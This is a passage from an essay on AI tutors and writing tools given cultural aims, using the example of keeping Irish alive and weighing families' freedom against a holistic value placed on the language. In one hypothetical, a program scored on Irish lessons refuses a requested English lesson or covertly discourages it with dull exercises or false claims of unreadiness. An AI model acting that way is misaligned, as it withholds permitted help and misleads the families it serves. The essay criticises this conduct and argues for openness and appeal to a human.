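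A third objective is to support the culture without removing or hiding any option. The program would offer good lessons, help learners find people to talk to and produce books in the language, but anyone who asked for something else would get equally good help. This makes members' freedom a constraint that no gain for the language can outweigh. Kazeev and Phan treat honesty the same way. They argue that a program judged only by outcomes will find that some lies work, such as exaggerating a treatment's benefits so that patients keep taking it. Their definition of dishonesty includes strategically incomplete answers, which would cover a tutor that leaves the English summer course off its list.

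But they allow a program some freedom in framing and emphasis, and the email experiment suggests that this could still give it considerable influence. Both drafts were optional, but people mostly sent the one they got. So a default can determine much of the outcome without removing or hiding anything. The third objective therefore also needs a rule letting families see the default and change it permanently, so they don't have to decline it every day.

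This objective has a weakness, because it would let all 100 families switch. But the program could help in other ways. In the tipping game, where a family does better by keeping the language if more than 40 others do, the program could collect pledges that take effect only once 42 families have signed, so that each could rely on 41 others. If a family does better by switching whatever the others do, pledges are less reliable, and the program could at most help parents put a binding rule to a vote.

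### A weight on the culture itself

The board might also add a holistic term to the objective, which would value the culture in itself, beyond its worth to any individual. In the first version of the 100-family example, a family that switches languages gains 3, but each of the 100 families loses 0.05, or 5 in all, so the members end up 2 worse off in total. A program that only added up their interests would favour keeping the language even without a holistic term.

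In the second version, where the loss to each family is 0.02, one switch leaves the members 1 better off in total. Suppose the program also subtracts an amount w for every family that switches. It allows the switch if w is below 1 and prevents it if w is above 1. With a weight of 2, it would keep all 100 families in the language. Each family would miss out on a gain of 1, and the program would record a benefit of 200 that no member receives.

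| Loss to each family per switch | Total effect of one switch on members | No holistic term | Weight of 0.5 | Weight of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2 | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| 0.028 | +0.2 | Allows it | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| 0.02 | +1 | Allows it | Allows it | Prevents it |
| 0.005 | +2.5 | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |

The term changes the decision only in the middle rows, where members gain overall from the switch, so there it works against their combined interests. It adds nothing when a program guards the language because its members want it to.

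Even with no holistic term, a program that adds up the families' interests can override some of them without their consent. Suppose only ten of the hundred families want to switch, each would gain 4 by switching, and each switch sets every family back 0.05. Each switch then produces a gain of 4 and a total loss of 5, so the program would hold the ten families back for the sake of the other ninety. A legislature would at least have to pass a law to do this. The families therefore need the constraint on removing options whichever sum the program uses.

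The program can take uncertainty into account without the term, though a supporter might defend the term as insurance against error because nobody can measure a loss of 0.02 precisely. If the families are in the first version with probability p and in the second otherwise, the expected effect of a switch on members is 1 − 3p. This is negative if p is above one third, so the members' own interests then favour keeping the language.

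### Descendants and outsiders

The sums so far count only current members of the 100 families. Suppose each switch also means a loss of 2 for future grandchildren, because they can't talk to older relatives or read the family's letters. One switch in the second version then has a total effect of −1, and the program would prevent it. But another designer could just as easily add a gain of 3 for the grandchildren's better jobs. Neither designer knows which guess will turn out to be right, and the program's own lessons would influence the outcome. So a program's estimate of what descendants will want is a weak reason to overrule their parents.

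Outsiders raise the opposite problem because there are so many of them. If a million people abroad would each lose two-millionths of a unit when a family gives up its language, their total loss of 2 would outweigh the members' gain of 1. Mild regret among people who will never speak the language could then keep 100 families speaking it. It seems fairer to let outsiders make offers to families, who could refuse them. In the second version, a family that switches while the others stay ends up 2.98 better off, so an offer worth slightly more than that, perhaps a better local school or job, could persuade it to stay.

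### What can be said for the holistic term

The strongest argument for a holistic term is that software may create the wishes it then satisfies. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes people's preferences as well as reflecting them. Suppose the gain from switching to English rises from 3 to 6 over twenty years only because every good program works better in English. A program that counts interests would treat this as a reason to help families switch, while one with a holistic term would resist the change. Good software in the small language would be a better remedy, but a board that valued the language only for its present uses might decide not to pay for it.

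The term also reflects many people's belief that the world loses something when a language disappears, even if its speakers gave it up freely and don't mind. Taylor's idea of irreducibly social goods helps to explain that belief but doesn't prove it.

These are good reasons for the board to spend money and effort on the language. The board could use them to decide which elderly speakers to record first, or whether to write a dictionary that few people will buy. None of this takes anything from a family that leaves. The value of the culture itself can therefore guide what the program offers, while the constraint prevents the program from withholding anything.

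A small weight can't reliably replace the constraint, because a designer can't choose a safe weight without knowing how much members gain from each switch, and nobody has measured that. In the second version, a weight of 0.5 is harmless only because the members gain 1 from each switch. If they gained 0.2, as in the second row of the table, the program would override them at the same weight. The constraint doesn't depend on the size of the gain, although a program with a large weight would still need a limit on how often it may try to persuade.

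### A family asks for English

Suppose a school in Ireland's Gaeltacht gives its pupils a tutoring program meant to keep Irish alive. A family that speaks Irish at home asks it to teach their nine-year-old daughter written English. The experiments above tested writing tools rather than tutors with a cultural aim, so we have to infer what such a tutor should do from those experiments and from the debate about governments.

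A program that followed present wishes would teach the girl the English lesson she asked for. If English lessons were more popular, it would have no reason to improve the Irish ones. If a program maximised the share of lessons in Irish, her request would lower its score. It might refuse, or discourage her less openly by setting dull exercises or telling her she wasn't ready. Under the third objective, it would teach her English as well as it could, offer to explain the grammar in Irish, and perhaps mention a local Irish reading group once, without pressing her further.

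The request probably doesn't threaten Irish. The girl is adding a language, and in the model by Mira and Paredes that included bilinguals, this could let a weaker language survive. A program that treated English lessons as abandoning Irish would push the family to choose between two languages they had meant to combine, and they might well choose another tutor that taught only English.

A harder case is a mother who tells the program to speak only English to her daughter. The program could fairly tell her once that the girl may lose fluency that would be hard to regain, and then do as she asks. It could also ask whether she would have kept to Irish if the neighbours had, and pass her answer to the school with her permission. That would help the school find out whether families are giving up Irish only because others have, which it can't learn from their requests alone.

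The school could also buy a program that teaches only Irish, just as it might buy a French textbook that doesn't teach German. Such a program doesn't restrict the family as long as it states its limits and they can easily find English lessons elsewhere. But if the same program ran all the homework, exams and reading lists, leaving out English would come close to what Quebec did when it closed English schools to some families.

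### Authority, appeal and exit

It also matters who gave the program its aim. In a research proposal, Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a program to hold them to their own longer-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals for them. Parents who tell the tutor to remind them to speak Irish at dinner are asking for consented guidance, and they can cancel it.

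The distinction is less helpful when a community and one of its members disagree, because Laukkonen and colleagues want both users and communities to keep the power to decide. For example, a school's parents may vote for an Irish-only tutor while one family wants English. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, observe that societies function despite deep disagreement because they have ways of settling conflicts. They suspect that aligning AI with a single set of values may mean one group imposes its values on others. Their view suggests that the tutor should leave such a dispute to the parents' committee, the council or a court.

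None of these papers draws this conclusion, but it follows that a program shouldn't restrict people in ways that the body behind it couldn't openly adopt as a rule. The parents in *Gosselin* could read the law that excluded their children, sue over it and campaign against it. A mother whose daughter gets slightly worse English lessons than she could have had doesn't know that there is anything to contest. A program that declines a request because of its cultural aim should therefore say so, name the body that set the aim, and tell the user how to reach a person who can overrule it. Kazeev and Phan similarly recommend that when a law requires a program to leave information out, the program should state that requirement alongside its answer wherever doing so is lawful.

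The appeal also has to be quick, because a nine-year-old who waits two years for English lessons won't start them until age eleven. The aim should expire unless the parents renew it, because the families who voted for it will have left the school within a few years.

The program must also keep members free to leave the group. Kukathas's critics argued that this freedom depends on education and some knowledge of the outside world, and a tutoring program may supply much of both. If it hid information about English courses, scholarships or jobs in Dublin, it would weaken the freedom that was supposed to justify the group's rules. The family should also be able to take the girl's schoolwork and records to another tutor, and the school shouldn't treat her differently for changing.

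### Whose Irish

Even a program that never refuses anyone can keep a culture from changing. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, criticise developers for reducing culture to fixed categories and lists of facts, such as "Singaporeans value being on time". They think a program can fit someone's culture only in a particular conversation, by responding to what that person means, and that users, not models, give an answer its cultural meaning.

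Sakai and colleagues recommend that email assistants adapt to users' styles, which could mean adapting to each person or to their nationality. A program that added apologies to every Japanese employee's emails would preserve a difference between Japan and the United States, but it would also make it harder for a young woman in Osaka to write bluntly to her boss, even if she thinks more bluntness would improve Japanese offices. Thejaswi and colleagues model personalised programs that learn partly from each writer's texts, so they can preserve variety without assigning anyone a culture.

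The same choice arises with an AI tutor for Irish. People who learned Irish at school and speak it daily may pronounce and phrase things differently from older people who grew up with it. Learners need a standard, and many would like to sound like the older speakers, so the tutor should offer that as an option. But if it accepted only the Irish in old recordings, it would keep correcting a girl in Dublin who chats with her friends in the Irish she learned at school, and she might well decide it was easier to speak English.
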